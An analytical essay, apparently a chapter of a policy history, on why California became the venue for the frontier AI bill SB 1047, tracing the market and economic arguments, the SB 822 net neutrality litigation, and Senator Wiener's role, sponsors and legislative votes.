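A manufacturer that wants to sell cars in California has to meet the state's emissions standard. It can build a cleaner car for California and a cheaper one for the rest of the country, as some manufacturers did for years. But two versions require separate parts, tests and stock. Once it costs less to build every car to the stricter standard than to keep two versions, drivers in Ohio get the Californian car too, even though Ohio's legislature didn't vote for the standard.

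Companies in Detroit and Tokyo changed their cars because Californians bought them, and the location of their factories had little to do with it. An AI law could have affected a developer with no staff in the state in the same way, provided the Californian market was worth keeping. California had nearly 40 million people and, according to the California Governor's Office's *California is home to 32 of the top 50 AI companies* (2025), the fifth largest economy in the world.

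In one respect, a rule on training should spread more easily than a rule on car exhaust. A car company can put different equipment into cars on the same assembly line, but a developer trains a frontier model once, at a cost that the bill put above $100 million. It would have to pay for training twice to give Californians a more carefully trained model than Texans. Likewise, if it protects the model from theft or builds a way to shut it down, those precautions exist for everyone.

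However, a developer can leave the California market more easily than a car company can. It has no dealerships to close, and it can block Californian users with software and let them back in later. It would lose their payments, and a San Francisco company would be in the odd position of withholding its product from its home state. Blocking also fails for models that anyone can download, so a developer that published one would have had to comply, stop publishing, or risk a lawsuit from the Attorney General. Rahman and colleagues found that 38 of their 81 large models were downloadable, though these were mostly smaller than the leading proprietary ones.

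The effect would have been weakest on companies with little Californian business to lose. Zhipu AI sold mainly in China, and California would have struggled to collect a court penalty from Aramco for a model the company used in Saudi Arabia. Wiener's "global impact" is plausible for users of American models around the world, but much less so for Chinese and Saudi developers.

His two arguments are also in tension. He told TIME that California's rules mattered because innovation happened there, but he told people who threatened to move that the rules would still apply to them because they would still have customers in California. The second argument may be right, but if so, California's advantage is the size of its market. That distinguishes it from Wyoming more than from Texas, which has about 30 million people and could have made much the same demand. Location matters most for unreleased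 models and laboratory staff, because the state cannot rely on sales to Californians to apply its rules to them.

### What the state had to lose

Having the developers nearby also gave California reasons to regulate them lightly. TIME pointed out that a state's wish for growth could conflict with its efforts to regulate the AI companies it hosts. The magazine compared Newsom's approach with that of Britain, where Google DeepMind is based and the government had warned against "heavy-handed" rules. Washington State, where Microsoft and Amazon are based, did not pass a bill like SB 1047 in 2024 either, so hosting AI developers is evidently not enough to produce such a law.

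Newsom's executive order of September 2023 shows how he wanted to handle the conflict. In *Governor Newsom Signs Executive Order to Prepare California* (2023), the California Governor's Office promised a "measured approach" that would protect against harm "while remaining the world's AI leader". Newsom said he and his officials were "neither frozen by the fears nor hypnotized by the upside".

Most of the order was about how the state would use generative AI, and it imposed no duties on the companies that built the models. Newsom told agencies to report on promising uses and their risks within 60 days, to issue rules for buying AI tools by January 2024, to list their own high-risk uses, and to consider pilot projects by July. He also asked for a formal partnership with Stanford and the University of California, Berkeley, and for a joint summit in 2024. Another instruction, closer to the subject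 of SB 1047, gave state security agencies until March 2024 to analyse how generative AI could threaten California's energy infrastructure, including in ways that might cause mass casualties, and to recommend how to keep such systems "under effective human control".

The industry had little reason to object to the order. The California Chamber of Commerce, the state's main business lobby, welcomed it in CalChamber's *Governor Orders California Agencies to Study AI Uses, Risks* and hoped it would "help to nurture" the state's lead in technology. Ten months later the Chamber warned that SB 1047 could drive companies out of the state, according to ABC News. Most of that change was probably because the order called for a study of AI, while the bill would have imposed a legal duty on its developers.

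The state had money at stake as well. California taxes personal income, including what employees earn from company shares, so well-paid engineers in San Francisco help pay for schools in Fresno. AI's share of that revenue in 2024 is hard to establish, but state officials clearly expected it to grow. Their November 2023 report cited a forecast that the world market for generative AI would reach $42.6 billion that year, and spoke of encouraging businesses "to locate and hire here in California". Wiener had to think about the budget too. KQED's *California Lawmakers Take On AI Regulation With a Host of Bills* noted that he had just become chair of the Senate's budget committee when he was promoting SB 1047.

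By July 2024 Newsom was warning that overregulation could put the state in a "perilous position", although he declined to comment on the bill. Google and Meta opposed the bill. In August Wiener made concessions, dropping a proposed state body to oversee models and replacing a criminal penalty for lying to the government with a civil one. Anthropic, which had criticised an earlier version, then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Developers also lobby in Washington, so their influence on the text does not prove that California was easier to sway than Congress, but a warning that they might move jobs elsewhere would carry more weight with a governor than with a president.

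OpenAI made roughly that argument in a letter on 21 August. Brice reported its claim that companies would leave California if the bill passed. Wiener called this a "tired argument", and he had a good reply for a company that wanted to escape the law, since the law would still have applied to OpenAI if it moved its head office to Austin but went on serving Californians.

Leaving would also have been difficult. Brookings' *Without intervention, generative AI jobs will continue to cluster* reports that nearly a quarter of American job postings in generative AI in the year to July 2023 were in the Bay Area. It also cites research by the economist Nicholas Bloom, who followed 29 new technologies and found that the places where they began kept a lasting advantage in the jobs those technologies created. A company that left would have had to persuade its researchers to move while its competitors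 in the Bay Area were hiring.

Wiener's reply does not address smaller moves. A company could keep its headquarters in San Francisco but open its next office or hire its next thousand employees elsewhere, perhaps out of irritation with the legislature or fear of what it would pass next. Founders who had not yet chosen a city could also start their companies elsewhere. None of them would escape SB 1047 by doing so, but California would still lose the tax revenue. Newsom had reason to worry about this even if he thought OpenAI was bluffing.

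Newsom vetoed the bill, so nobody found out whether it would have driven AI companies out of California. Later counts show no general departure, though they concern other years and other laws. The Governor's Office claimed in March 2025 that California had 32 of the top 50 AI companies, and the Washington Examiner's *Newsom unveils AI order aimed at protecting workers from job disruption* gave a later figure of 33. Brookings' *Mapping the AI economy*, a 2025 update of the earlier research, still listed San Francisco and San Jose as the country's two AI "superstars".

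Newsom continued to cite California's position as a reason for the state to act. In *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order* (California Governor's Office, 2026), he called the state "the birthplace of innovation" and promised to use "every tool we have" to make companies protect people's rights. But he had also cited that position in his September 2024 message vetoing a bill, when he reminded the legislature that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

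## The view that California steps in when Washington does not

In August 2024, OpenAI argued that Congress should handle AI safety. Wiener replied in a statement that, by this reasoning, "California never would have passed its data privacy law", and Californians would have had no protection for their data (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*).

Senator Scott Wiener had argued from the start that California steps in when Washington does not. When he published SB 294 in September 2023, his office wrote that California had a long history of leading the country on technology, citing his 2018 net neutrality law, SB 822. In February 2024 he told Albergotti that "the federal government failed around net neutrality, so we stepped in", and said the same about data privacy. That August, replying to a critical letter from Zoe Lofgren, a House Democrat from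 San Jose, he added social media to the list and wrote that, apart from banning TikTok, Congress had passed no major technology law since people used floppy disks to share data (Wiener 2024, *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*).

In 2023 Scott Wiener's office described California as a state that leads, but in 2024 he described it as filling "the void left by Congressional inaction" (quoted in Fortune, 2024). The earlier argument could justify legislating even while Congress was working on the same subject, whereas the later one depended on Congress failing to act. SB 822 was his best evidence for both arguments, because he had written it and it had survived in court.

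### The federal rules that SB 822 replaced

Net neutrality is the rule that internet providers may not block or slow lawful traffic, or charge to prioritize it. In *ACA Connects v. Bonta* (2022), the federal appeals court decision on SB 822, Judge Mary Schroeder of the Ninth Circuit compared data to cars on a highway and providers to the companies that build and maintain the exit ramps to people's homes. A company that controls the ramp can close it to a competitor. She cited a 2005 case in which a provider had blocked network ports that rival services used. The case ended in a fine and a settlement with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates communications.

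The FCC's power over internet providers depends on how it classifies broadband under the Communications Act. If broadband is a "telecommunications service", the agency can regulate providers as common carriers, which must serve everyone on equal terms, as telephone companies do. If it is an "information service", the agency has much weaker powers. For years the FCC classified broadband as an information service but tried to impose net neutrality anyway, and the courts repeatedly struck down its rules. In February 2015 it reclassified broadband as a telecommunications service and adopted new rules, which an appeals court upheld the next year.

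In December 2017, during Donald Trump's first year as president, the FCC voted to repeal its net neutrality rules. According to the California Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 822* (2018), a staff analysis for legislators, the agency reasoned that providers had publicly opposed blocking and slowing traffic, and that customers, market incentives and the threat of antitrust action would hold them to that position. The FCC reclassified broadband as an information service and required providers only to disclose such practices. The repeal took effect in June 2018.

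The FCC also tried to prevent states from replacing the rules. In its Preemption Directive, it claimed to override any state or local measure that would restore a rule the agency had repealed.

Many states ignored the directive. By August 2018, the committee's staff had counted more than 65 bills in 29 states, executive orders from six governors, and new laws in Oregon, Vermont and Washington State, which had acted first, in March. California was by far the largest state to join the movement.

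### How the bill almost failed

Wiener's bill contained the three main bans from 2015, on blocking, slowing traffic and paid priority. It also set fixed rules for two practices that the FCC had preferred to judge case by case.

SB 822 restricted zero-rating, in which a provider does not count some traffic towards a customer's data limit. A phone company could not exempt its own video service while counting a competitor's, but it could exempt a whole category of services if nobody paid it to do so. The bill also covered the points where data enters a provider's network from outside, because Wiener did not want providers that could no longer charge for a fast lane to collect the same fee there. The bill applied only to service for customers in California, and its findings cited the state's police power.

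The state Senate passed the bill by 23 votes to 12 and sent it to the Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance, whose chair, Miguel Santiago, was also a Democrat. Late on 19 June 2018, Santiago sent the members amendments that removed many of the bill's protections. The Benton Institute's *California net neutrality bill ‘eviscerated’ in Assembly committee meeting* reported that the committee adopted them the next morning, eight to none, before Wiener had testified. "It is no longer a net neutrality bill," Wiener said. He tried to withdraw it, but the committee passed it eight to two, according to Community Networks' *California's Proposed Network Neutrality Legislation Resuscitated*.

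In *Senator Wiener’s Statement on Gutting of Net Neutrality Bill in Assembly Committee*, Senator Scott Wiener said he was still willing to negotiate but would not support a weak bill. Six days later, he asked the Assembly's privacy committee to approve the text he had condemned. Blum (2018), in *“Fake net neutrality bill” moves ahead in California assembly*, explained that he did so because a defeat there would have killed the bill, and he wanted time to reach a deal with Santiago. Wiener promised to withdraw the bill if he could not reach one.

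In early July 2018, Senator Scott Wiener reached a deal to restore his net neutrality bill's rules on access fees, zero-rating and network entry points. His office's *Senators Wiener and De Leon and Assemblymembers Santiago and Bonta Announce Agreement* set out the terms. Kevin de León, who had his own net neutrality bill, and Rob Bonta, an assemblyman from Oakland, joined the agreement. Both houses approved the new text by the end of August, and Governor Jerry Brown signed it on 30 September.

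AT&T, Verizon, T-Mobile and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, as did dozens of local business and community groups, including the NAACP's state conference. Its supporters included civil liberties organisations and technology companies such as Reddit, GitHub, Etsy and Twilio, which depended on providers to carry their traffic. Wiener told Mission Local in 2026 that it had been a "brutal fight" with every telecom and cable company.

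van Schewick (2018), in *Gov. Jerry Brown Signs SB 822, Restoring Net Neutrality to California*, called it the first state law to restore all the 2015 protections "comprehensively". The adverb matters, since three states had already legislated. California's claim to lead on net neutrality depends on how thorough its law was, because other states were quicker.

### The federal government sues

The Justice Department sued California the same day. Attorney General Jeff Sessions said that under the Constitution "states do not regulate interstate commerce". FCC chairman Ajit Pai called the internet "inherently an interstate information service" and said only the federal government could set policy for it. He also defended zero-rated data plans, which SB 822 would often ban and which he said were popular with lower-income customers.

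Four trade associations of internet providers filed their own suit. California was meanwhile suing the FCC in Washington over the 2017 repeal, along with other states, consumer groups and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. That case would decide whether the Preemption Directive was valid, so the parties in California agreed to wait for it. The state also agreed not to enforce SB 822 until then, so the law had no practical effect for more than two years after Brown signed it.

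### *Mozilla v. FCC*

The federal appeals court for the District of Columbia decided the case on 1 October 2019, and each side won something.

The appeals court upheld the FCC's repeal itself. In the 2005 case *Brand X*, the Supreme Court had found the Communications Act ambiguous about broadband and let the agency choose a reasonable classification. The appeals court considered itself bound by that decision, although two of its three judges doubted that the reasoning still suited the way people used the internet.

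The states won on preemption. A federal agency has only the powers that Congress gives it, and the court held that the FCC could override state rules only where it had authority to regulate. The FCC had that authority while broadband was classified as a telecommunications service. When it reclassified broadband as an information service, it lost the power both to impose net neutrality rules and to forbid state versions. The court vacated the directive because the agency had "not shown legal authority" for it, as the law firm Jones Day (2019) summarised the result.

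The FCC had argued that Congress let it choose the service's category, and that it had made its choice because it wanted light regulation nationwide. The majority answered that the authority to classify a service did not include the authority to impose the policy behind that choice on every state. They wrote that agency officials "cannot invest themselves with power that Congress has not conferred". Judge Stephen Williams disagreed on this point and would have upheld the directive.

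The court had rejected a blanket ban on state rules but had not approved any particular state law. The providers could still argue that SB 822 conflicted with federal policy, and they went back to California to do so.

### *ACA Connects v. Bonta*

The Justice Department withdrew its suit after Joe Biden became president. In February 2021 a federal district judge, John Mendez, refused the trade associations' request to suspend SB 822 while their case continued. They appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, which heard the case that September. Rob Bonta, who had helped rescue the bill in the Assembly, was by then the state's attorney general and had to defend the law.

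The associations' main argument was that the FCC had wanted no net neutrality rules anywhere and California had brought them back. They relied on *Ray v. Atlantic Richfield*, a 1978 Supreme Court case about oil tankers in Puget Sound. Congress had given the secretary of transportation authority over the size of the ships, and he had decided not to ban large ones. The Court held that Washington State could not ban them either, so a federal decision not to regulate something can bind the states.

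Schroeder, writing for the court, accepted that principle but noted that the secretary could have banned the tankers, while the FCC had given up its power to ban blocking and throttling. She found a closer match in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986). The FCC had tried to make states follow its accounting rules for the depreciation of telephone equipment when they set local rates, because it thought this would encourage competition. The Supreme Court ruled that the agency could not override the states, however beneficial its policy might be, because the Communications Act left local rates to them.

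The associations replied that the FCC had used its authority when it chose a category for broadband. Schroeder agreed, but said that the choice removed the agency's power to make net neutrality rules. The FCC had acknowledged in its repeal order that it could find no statutory authority for such rules, so it could not plausibly tell a court that it still had enough authority to stop California from making them.

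The associations also relied on the Communications Act, which forbids treating a company as a common carrier except where it provides telecommunications services. They took this to cover treatment by the states as well. Schroeder read it as a limit on the FCC alone, because the provision refers to treatment "under this chapter" of federal law. Congress had expressly overridden state law elsewhere in the same Act, so it evidently knew how to do so. A 1996 statute amending the Act also barred courts from inferring that its amendments displaced state laws unless they did so expressly.

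The associations' broadest claim was that only the federal government could regulate interstate communications. This claim, which was close to what Sessions and Pai had said in 2018, also failed. SB 822 covered only service to customers in California. Maine, Nevada and Minnesota already had privacy laws for broadband providers, and the FCC itself accepted that states could police fraud and unfair business practices in the industry.

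The Ninth Circuit upheld Mendez's ruling on 28 January 2022. Davis Wright Tremaine (2022), a law firm, noted that the decision left SB 822 in full effect while the dispute over its permanent validity continued. In a separate opinion, Judge Clifford Wallace also warned the parties not to treat a ruling on temporary relief as a final judgment. But the case went no further, as the court declined to rehear it that April and the associations dropped their suit in May.

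Other courts might have decided differently. The Federalist Society's *The Preemption Predicament Over Broadband Internet Access Services* cites 2007 and 2018 decisions in which the Eighth Circuit held that state regulation of an information service conflicted with a federal policy of leaving it unregulated. Pai had relied on the 2018 decision. The Congressional Research Service's *ACA Connects v. Bonta* (2022) noted that the Ninth Circuit's ruling bound courts in that circuit, including those in Washington and Oregon, but was only persuasive authority elsewhere.

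### Where SB 822 stood in 2024 and after

When Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, he could point to California's net neutrality law, which had survived a federal lawsuit, an industry lawsuit and the FCC's attempt to forbid it. No federal net neutrality rules were in force at the time. In April, the FCC under Biden reclassified broadband again and restored the 2015 rules, but the Sixth Circuit put them on hold that summer before they could take effect.

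| Period | Federal net neutrality rules | SB 822 |
|---|---|---|
| June 2015 to June 2018 | In force | Not yet law |
| June 2018 to February 2021 | None | Signed in September 2018; state agrees not to enforce it |
| February 2021 to April 2024 | None | Enforceable |
| April 2024 to January 2025 | Adopted by the FCC, then on hold | Enforceable |
| Since 2 January 2025 | None | Enforceable |

On 2 January 2025 the Sixth Circuit struck down the new rules, for reasons that made SB 822 more important than it had been during the earlier reversals. Until 2024 courts had deferred to the FCC's reading of an ambiguous statute, so the agency could switch broadband from one category to the other whenever the presidency changed hands. In June 2024 the Supreme Court ended that deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, so the Sixth Circuit interpreted the Communications Act for itself and concluded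 that broadband is an information service. According to Inside Global Tech's *Sixth Circuit Strikes Down FCC Net Neutrality Rules* (2025), the FCC would generally have no direct role in regulating broadband "absent action by Congress".

Combined with *Mozilla* and *ACA Connects*, this meant that opponents of net neutrality had won the argument over classification but had also weakened the case for federal preemption. The Congressional Research Service's *No More Deference* (2025) concluded that regulation would revert to the states unless Congress or the Supreme Court intervened, and that the FCC was unlikely to be able to preempt state laws. SB 822 had begun as a replacement for rules that a friendlier FCC might restore. After January 2025 it was the main protection Californians had, and no future FCC could easily make it redundant.

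The decision came three months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so it cannot explain what legislators did in 2024. But it supports a point Wiener had made to Albergotti about Biden's executive order, that federal standards are not secure until Congress writes them into a statute.

*Mozilla* and *ACA Connects* concerned an agency's power to displace state law. Congress can displace state law even without replacing it, which would become important in later disputes over AI laws.

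### The privacy act and the children's design code

Wiener's other favourite precedent was the California Consumer Privacy Act, also from 2018. It gave Californians the right to know what personal information companies held about them, to have it deleted, and to stop companies selling it. Congress had still not passed a general privacy law by 2024, so the act fits his description of a federal gap well.

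But a ballot campaign prompted the legislature to fill that gap. Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, paid for the campaign, which collected more than 600,000 signatures to put a privacy measure before voters. He offered to withdraw the measure if lawmakers passed an acceptable bill in time. Technology companies disliked the bill but disliked the ballot measure more, partly because a law that voters pass is much harder to amend. The bill's author was Ed Chau, an assemblyman from the Los Angeles area, not Wiener. The legislature passed it and Brown signed it on 28 June 2018, the last day Mactaggart could withdraw his measure.

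The privacy act is evidence that California voters can pressure their legislature by threatening a ballot measure. Nobody threatened to put SB 1047 on the ballot, so Wiener had to persuade his colleagues without that pressure.

The California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act of 2022 is closer to SB 1047 in form. Buffy Wicks, an Oakland Democrat, wrote it with a Republican colleague, Jordan Cunningham, and based it on a British code. Companies whose online services children were likely to use would have to assess the risks to children before releasing new features, and set privacy protections high by default. SB 1047 would likewise have made companies assess a product's dangers before release and write down how they planned to address them.

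The design code has fared much worse in court than SB 822. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, argued that the code violated the First Amendment. A federal judge, Beth Labson Freeman, suspended the whole law on 18 September 2023, five days after Wiener published SB 294. In August 2024 the Ninth Circuit kept the risk-report requirement suspended because it made companies give opinions on whether content might harm children, and sent the rest of the case back to Freeman. She suspended the whole law again in March 2025, and the state appealed.

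Wiener did not mention this when he told Lofgren that California had "repeatedly stepped in" on social media. Stepping in takes more than passing a law, and by August 2024 the state's record on children's safety online was much weaker than its record on net neutrality.

The Center for AI Policy's *Congress Cannot Wait for Other Legislatures To Lead on AI* (2025) described these laws as part of a cycle in which "Europe acts, the US federal government dithers, and California copies Europe." The cycle fits the privacy act, which followed a European regulation, and the design code. But SB 822 copied rules that Washington had written and then repealed, and SB 1047 took its computing threshold from Biden's executive order.

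### How far the analogy holds

The federal gap in 2018 differed from the one in 2024. The FCC had adopted net neutrality rules, defended them in court and then repealed them. In a statement in the committee analysis, Wiener said that the federal government had "abandoned" its protections and walked away from its authority, leaving the matter "up to the states". In 2024, there were no federal safety duties for frontier developers to repeal, because none had existed. Biden's administration was collecting reports from developers and building an AI Safety Institute when Wiener introduced his AI bill. He could fairly complain that this was too little and might not last, but the federal government was far from abandoning the issue.

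Legislators writing SB 822 could also start from the FCC's 2015 rules, its long explanation of them and the decision that upheld them. Providers had already operated under the rules for three years. Even so, the committee's staff warned that turning a federal regulation into state law was difficult. The FCC could fill in details as problems arose, but California had no agency to do that, so the bill had to be more specific.

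That difficulty was greater for SB 1047, since nobody had enforced a duty to prevent an AI model from causing mass casualties. Wiener told Lofgren that developers had already promised to do most of what the bill required, in commitments to the White House and at a summit in Seoul, and that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, had issued detailed draft guidance. The promises show that the duties were not outlandish. But the promises were voluntary and the guidance was still a draft, so a court would have had far less to guide it than in a dispute over whether a provider had blocked a website.

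The two bills also differ in geographic reach. An internet provider connects particular homes and phones and can usually tell which are in California. SB 822 could therefore be limited to service in the state, which helped it in the Ninth Circuit. A frontier model has no separate California part, so duties about how it is trained affect people in every state. When Albergotti asked whether California was becoming the "de facto federal regulator", Wiener spoke instead of "California protecting California residents". That description fits SB 822 but understates the reach of SB 1047, and Wiener went on to say that California set a standard for other states.

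A law about local connections can still change a national company's products in other states. When California began to enforce SB 822 in 2021, AT&T stopped exempting sponsored services from data limits in other states as well, saying that the internet did not recognise state borders.

The industry's position was different too. In 2018 the main opponents of SB 822 were telecom and cable companies, many of the largest based in other states, and part of California's technology industry supported the bill. In 2024 the companies facing regulation under SB 1047 included some of the most valuable in the Bay Area. A vote for SB 822 let legislators side with local start-ups against AT&T, which made it politically more comfortable than a vote for SB 1047.

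Party politics had also made it easier to legislate on net neutrality. PBS's *California's tough net neutrality bill prompts U.S. lawsuit* described SB 822 as the state's latest attempt to rebuff Trump's agenda. Its backers said much the same, with De León declaring that if Trump would not stand up to special interests, "the State of California will". In 2024 the president was a Democrat who had taken some interest in AI safety, and SB 1047's critics included Lofgren and Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker from San Francisco. Supporters therefore could not present the bill as resistance to Washington, as SB 822's backers had done.

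If a federal retreat were enough to produce state laws, they should have appeared in many states, as they did for net neutrality. There was no similar wave of frontier AI legislation in 2024. Even Washington State, which had acted on net neutrality before California did in 2018, did not join California on frontier AI.

### What the precedent explains

California legislators who had already voted on privacy, net neutrality and children's apps were unlikely to find it strange that a state should regulate AI, whatever they thought of a particular bill. Wiener told Lofgren that the legislature had started the session with more than 50 AI bills and that about 30 were still alive in August. Most concerned narrower subjects such as deepfakes and election advertising.

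It also explains some of Wiener's confidence. When opponents of SB 1047 predicted that companies would leave California, he replied that people had wrongly said the same about the privacy act. On preemption, judges had already rejected the argument that technology policy belonged to Washington in the case over his own law, SB 822. This confidence could mislead him, since SB 822 won partly because its reach was local and partly because the FCC had given up its authority. But the experience would have made a warning about federal lawsuits less frightening to him than it might have been to a legislator in a state that had never fought one.

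Wiener's experience probably mattered too. In 2018, after a committee removed much of his bill, he threatened to abandon it, then worked with the chairman responsible to restore most of it. He knew how to hold a coalition together while companies lobbied against it, and which concessions would leave a bill worth passing. It is hard to measure how much this helped SB 1047, but few state legislators had had a comparable success.

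The precedent does not explain why Wiener chose frontier AI, since Congress had neglected many other technology problems by 2023. Data privacy and social media had long histories of public complaint, and net neutrality had an organised movement of supporters who had just suffered a defeat. Frontier AI had neither when Wiener began work on it. According to Mission Local, he took it up after meeting people in San Francisco who feared that AI models might soon carry out cyberattacks, help to create biological weapons or escape human control.

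The precedent also did not determine whether a governor would sign a bill. Brown signed SB 822 without giving his reasons, although he must have expected a federal lawsuit. Six years later, Newsom vetoed SB 1047 when no such lawsuit was expected.

Wiener kept making the argument after he lost. At a conference in Washington in February 2026, he listed privacy, net neutrality and protecting children on social media as subjects on which Congress had failed and the states had to act, according to Route Fifty's *California senator dings ‘ham handed’ approach to AI preemption*. By May he was running for Congress on a platform that included making SB 822 national law. He told Mission Local that "in an ideal world" there would be federal standards for privacy, social media and AI.

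## The view that one senator and his legislature mattered most

Congress had passed nothing on frontier models by early 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic had their offices in San Francisco, and SB 822 had survived its legal challenges, but someone still had to choose to write a bill. Scott Wiener was best known for his work on housing. If he had spent the year on that alone, California might have passed its usual technology laws without one on frontier models.

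A fourth explanation is that California became the venue mainly because one state senator, Scott Wiener, took up the subject, found organisations to help him, and belonged to a legislature that could pass the resulting bill. Scott Alexander, who supported SB 1047 on his blog Astral Codex Ten, came close to this view when he wrote that a California bill that gets people's attention is usually one of Wiener's.

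### How the subject reached Wiener

Wiener told Piper (2024), a journalist at Vox, that the bill began in early 2023. He had started talking to people who built AI systems and to start-up founders, and then held "a series of salons and dinners" with them. He gave a slightly different account in the podcast interview *Sen. Scott Wiener on California Senate Bill 53* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025), saying that people he trusted who worked at AI laboratories or ran start-ups came to him and asked to talk about safety.

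The other accounts support the second version. A New York Times report, republished in the NZ Herald, describes Wiener attending salons where young researchers, entrepreneurs, activists and "amateur philosophers" discussed the future of AI. Alexander wrote that someone asked his former girlfriend to explain AI risk to a state senator, and that a few months later she heard the senator had taken it to heart. This is an anecdote from a supporter of the bill, but it fits the other accounts. People who worried about AI seem to have gone looking for a politician, and Wiener was receptive.

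According to Wiener, they worried that the country was relying on non-binding pledges from the laboratories, and they wanted to explore a policy response. He did not say that they asked for a state law. But a group of San Franciscans who wanted to talk to a politician had few choices. The city had one state senator, two members of the state Assembly, and Nancy Pelosi in Congress, who later opposed SB 1047.

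Location matters in this explanation too, but unlike in Hinton's argument, social gatherings mattered more than company headquarters. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer who worked on the bill for one of its sponsors, told Rodriguez, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that people at San Francisco get-togethers talked about these risks a great deal and that Wiener became "really taken with" them. A senator from Fresno would probably not have heard these conversations, but other San Francisco politicians could have, and none of them wrote a frontier AI bill.

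Wiener then spent most of 2023 consulting. In an August 2024 interview, *State Senator Scott Wiener on His Controversial AI Bill, SB 1047* (Frazier, Wiener and Patja, 2024), he said he had started "a year and a half ago", which agrees with the early 2023 date he gave Piper. The main product of that year was SB 294, which reflected those consultations. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener announced that the bill would require laboratories to practice "responsible scaling". They would present plans setting out which dangers they tested for, how they meant to improve the tests, what they would do if they saw warning signs, and when they would consider it dangerous to add unpredictable new capabilities. A reviewing body would assess their disclosures.

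Wiener had consulted Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center, which was developing this approach at the time. Anthropic published the first company policy under that name six days after SB 294 appeared. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers about the future of their field, praised the outline in the same press release, although Wiener's office did not say it had consulted her. Wiener had picked up the idea from a small research community before most legislators had heard of it.

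Wiener also chose to leave out some of that community's ideas. He told Piper that he had rejected licences for developers and strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it was careful. The licensing proposals in Washington would have required a new regulator or a much stronger existing one. Wiener's version required less of the state and was easier to defend to colleagues as a duty the companies had already accepted.

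Critics later accused Wiener of working in secret with one side of the debate. He told Frazier and colleagues in 2025 that he had texted a link to SB 294 to investors and senior people at technology companies, including some he expected to dislike it, and got little response: "you could hear a pin drop". He said he also sent a draft of SB 1047 to several people who later opposed it, and some of them told him it looked reasonable. Wiener had an interest in telling the story this way, but he had told Albergotti something similar in February 2024, before the fight began. He said then that he had braced himself for people to yell at him, but that more people seemed angry about his bill to cap the speed of new cars.

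Severe criticism of the bill began in the spring. Someone working on it told Lovely (*California’s AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, 2024) that Wiener had lost friends and political partners over the bill and persisted because he thought the risks were real. Wiener said in 2025 that the experience had been "exceptionally painful" and that he had lost supporters. He told Piper that representing San Francisco made him both the best author for the bill, because he knew so many people in AI, and the worst, because so many of his constituents were unhappy about it.

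Wiener's stubbornness helps explain how SB 1047 reached the governor's desk, but less about why he introduced it. He has said he expected a typical technology bill, with some opposition and negotiation. A more cautious senator who expected the same might have introduced it too.

### What the three sponsors wanted

The timing suggests that SB 1047 began with Wiener rather than with its sponsors. Calvin, who worked for one sponsor, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, told Rodriguez that Wiener published SB 294 first and then looked for groups to help turn it into a full bill. Some opponents saw SB 1047 as the work of its sponsors, above all the Action Fund. If they were right, explaining the venue would mean explaining why these organisations picked California.

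Calvin's word alone would not settle this, because sponsors usually like to give the legislator credit. But the press release for SB 294 named none of the three organisations, and the outline already contained the main elements of the later bill, including a duty on cloud companies to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a frontier model. TIME reported that the outline set no computing threshold and left open whether companies or individual staff should be liable. Calvin said that the sponsors put "technical meat on the bones", and that Wiener went through the details himself, though some legislators would have left them to staff.

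The Action Fund was the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation that published a one-sentence statement in 2023 ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, wanted the largest companies to find and remove dangerous behavior from their most expensive models. Calvin, like Wiener, described the bill as a way to make promises that companies had already made legally binding. Quach (2024), in *AI safety bill driven by fears Trump would reverse efforts to rein*, reported that the Center had received millions from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. She described the Center as part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has focused heavily on AI.

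Encode Justice wanted young people to have a say in how governments handled AI. Its founder, Sneha Revanur, said in Senator Scott Wiener's announcement of SB 1047 that the bill would protect "our generation and future generations of Californians". Dean Ball, a policy writer who opposed the bill, complained in a passage quoted by Alexander that the group had recruited more than a hundred members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, some of whom did not believe in catastrophic risk.

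Economic Security California was more concerned about who controlled the technology. Its director, Teri Olle, told Lovely that the people deciding on safety standards for AI could "fit in a minivan". She wanted the public to have a share in those decisions and in the technology, so she was especially keen on CalCompute, the public computing cluster. Alexander wrote that her organisation had come up with CalCompute and that "someone made some kind of deal" to combine its wishes with those of the safety groups. This is doubtful, at least as an account of how SB 1047 came together, because CalCompute was already in SB 294 and Wiener's office traced it to a Stanford proposal.

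The three sponsors made the bill harder to dismiss as the project of a few people worried about extinction. Olle, Revanur and Wiener all told Lovely that they were thinking about catastrophes well short of extinction. A legislator who cared little about biological weapons could still like the idea of giving universities and start-ups cheaper computing.

Quach reported another motive, the fear that Donald Trump would return to office and cancel Biden's executive order. Wiener repeated to her that an executive order was no substitute for a statute. Hendrycks said it would make things difficult if Trump took a strong stance against AI safety. This fear probably made the bill feel more urgent in 2024, but it cannot have been why Wiener started, since he published SB 294 more than six weeks before Biden signed the order.

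### What the legislature could offer

In Washington the same author and the same sponsors would have met the obstacles that stopped the federal proposals. Sacramento had fewer of them.

Democrats held 62 of the 80 seats in the Assembly and about four-fifths of the 40 in the Senate. SB 1047 needed 41 votes in the Assembly and 21 in the Senate, so Wiener could pass it without any Republicans, even if a fair number of Democrats didn't support it. The Senate approved the first version in May by 32 votes to one, according to Piper. By August the technology industry had mobilised, and Alexander gives the final votes as 29 to nine in the Senate and 49 to 15 in the Assembly, where at least 13 Democrats did not vote for the bill. In the US Senate, a contested bill also needed Republican votes, so a few Democratic defections would have defeated it.

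A supermajority in California can also override a governor's veto, but this was little help to Wiener. An override takes 54 votes in the Assembly, five more than he had, and the legislature had not overridden a governor in more than forty years.

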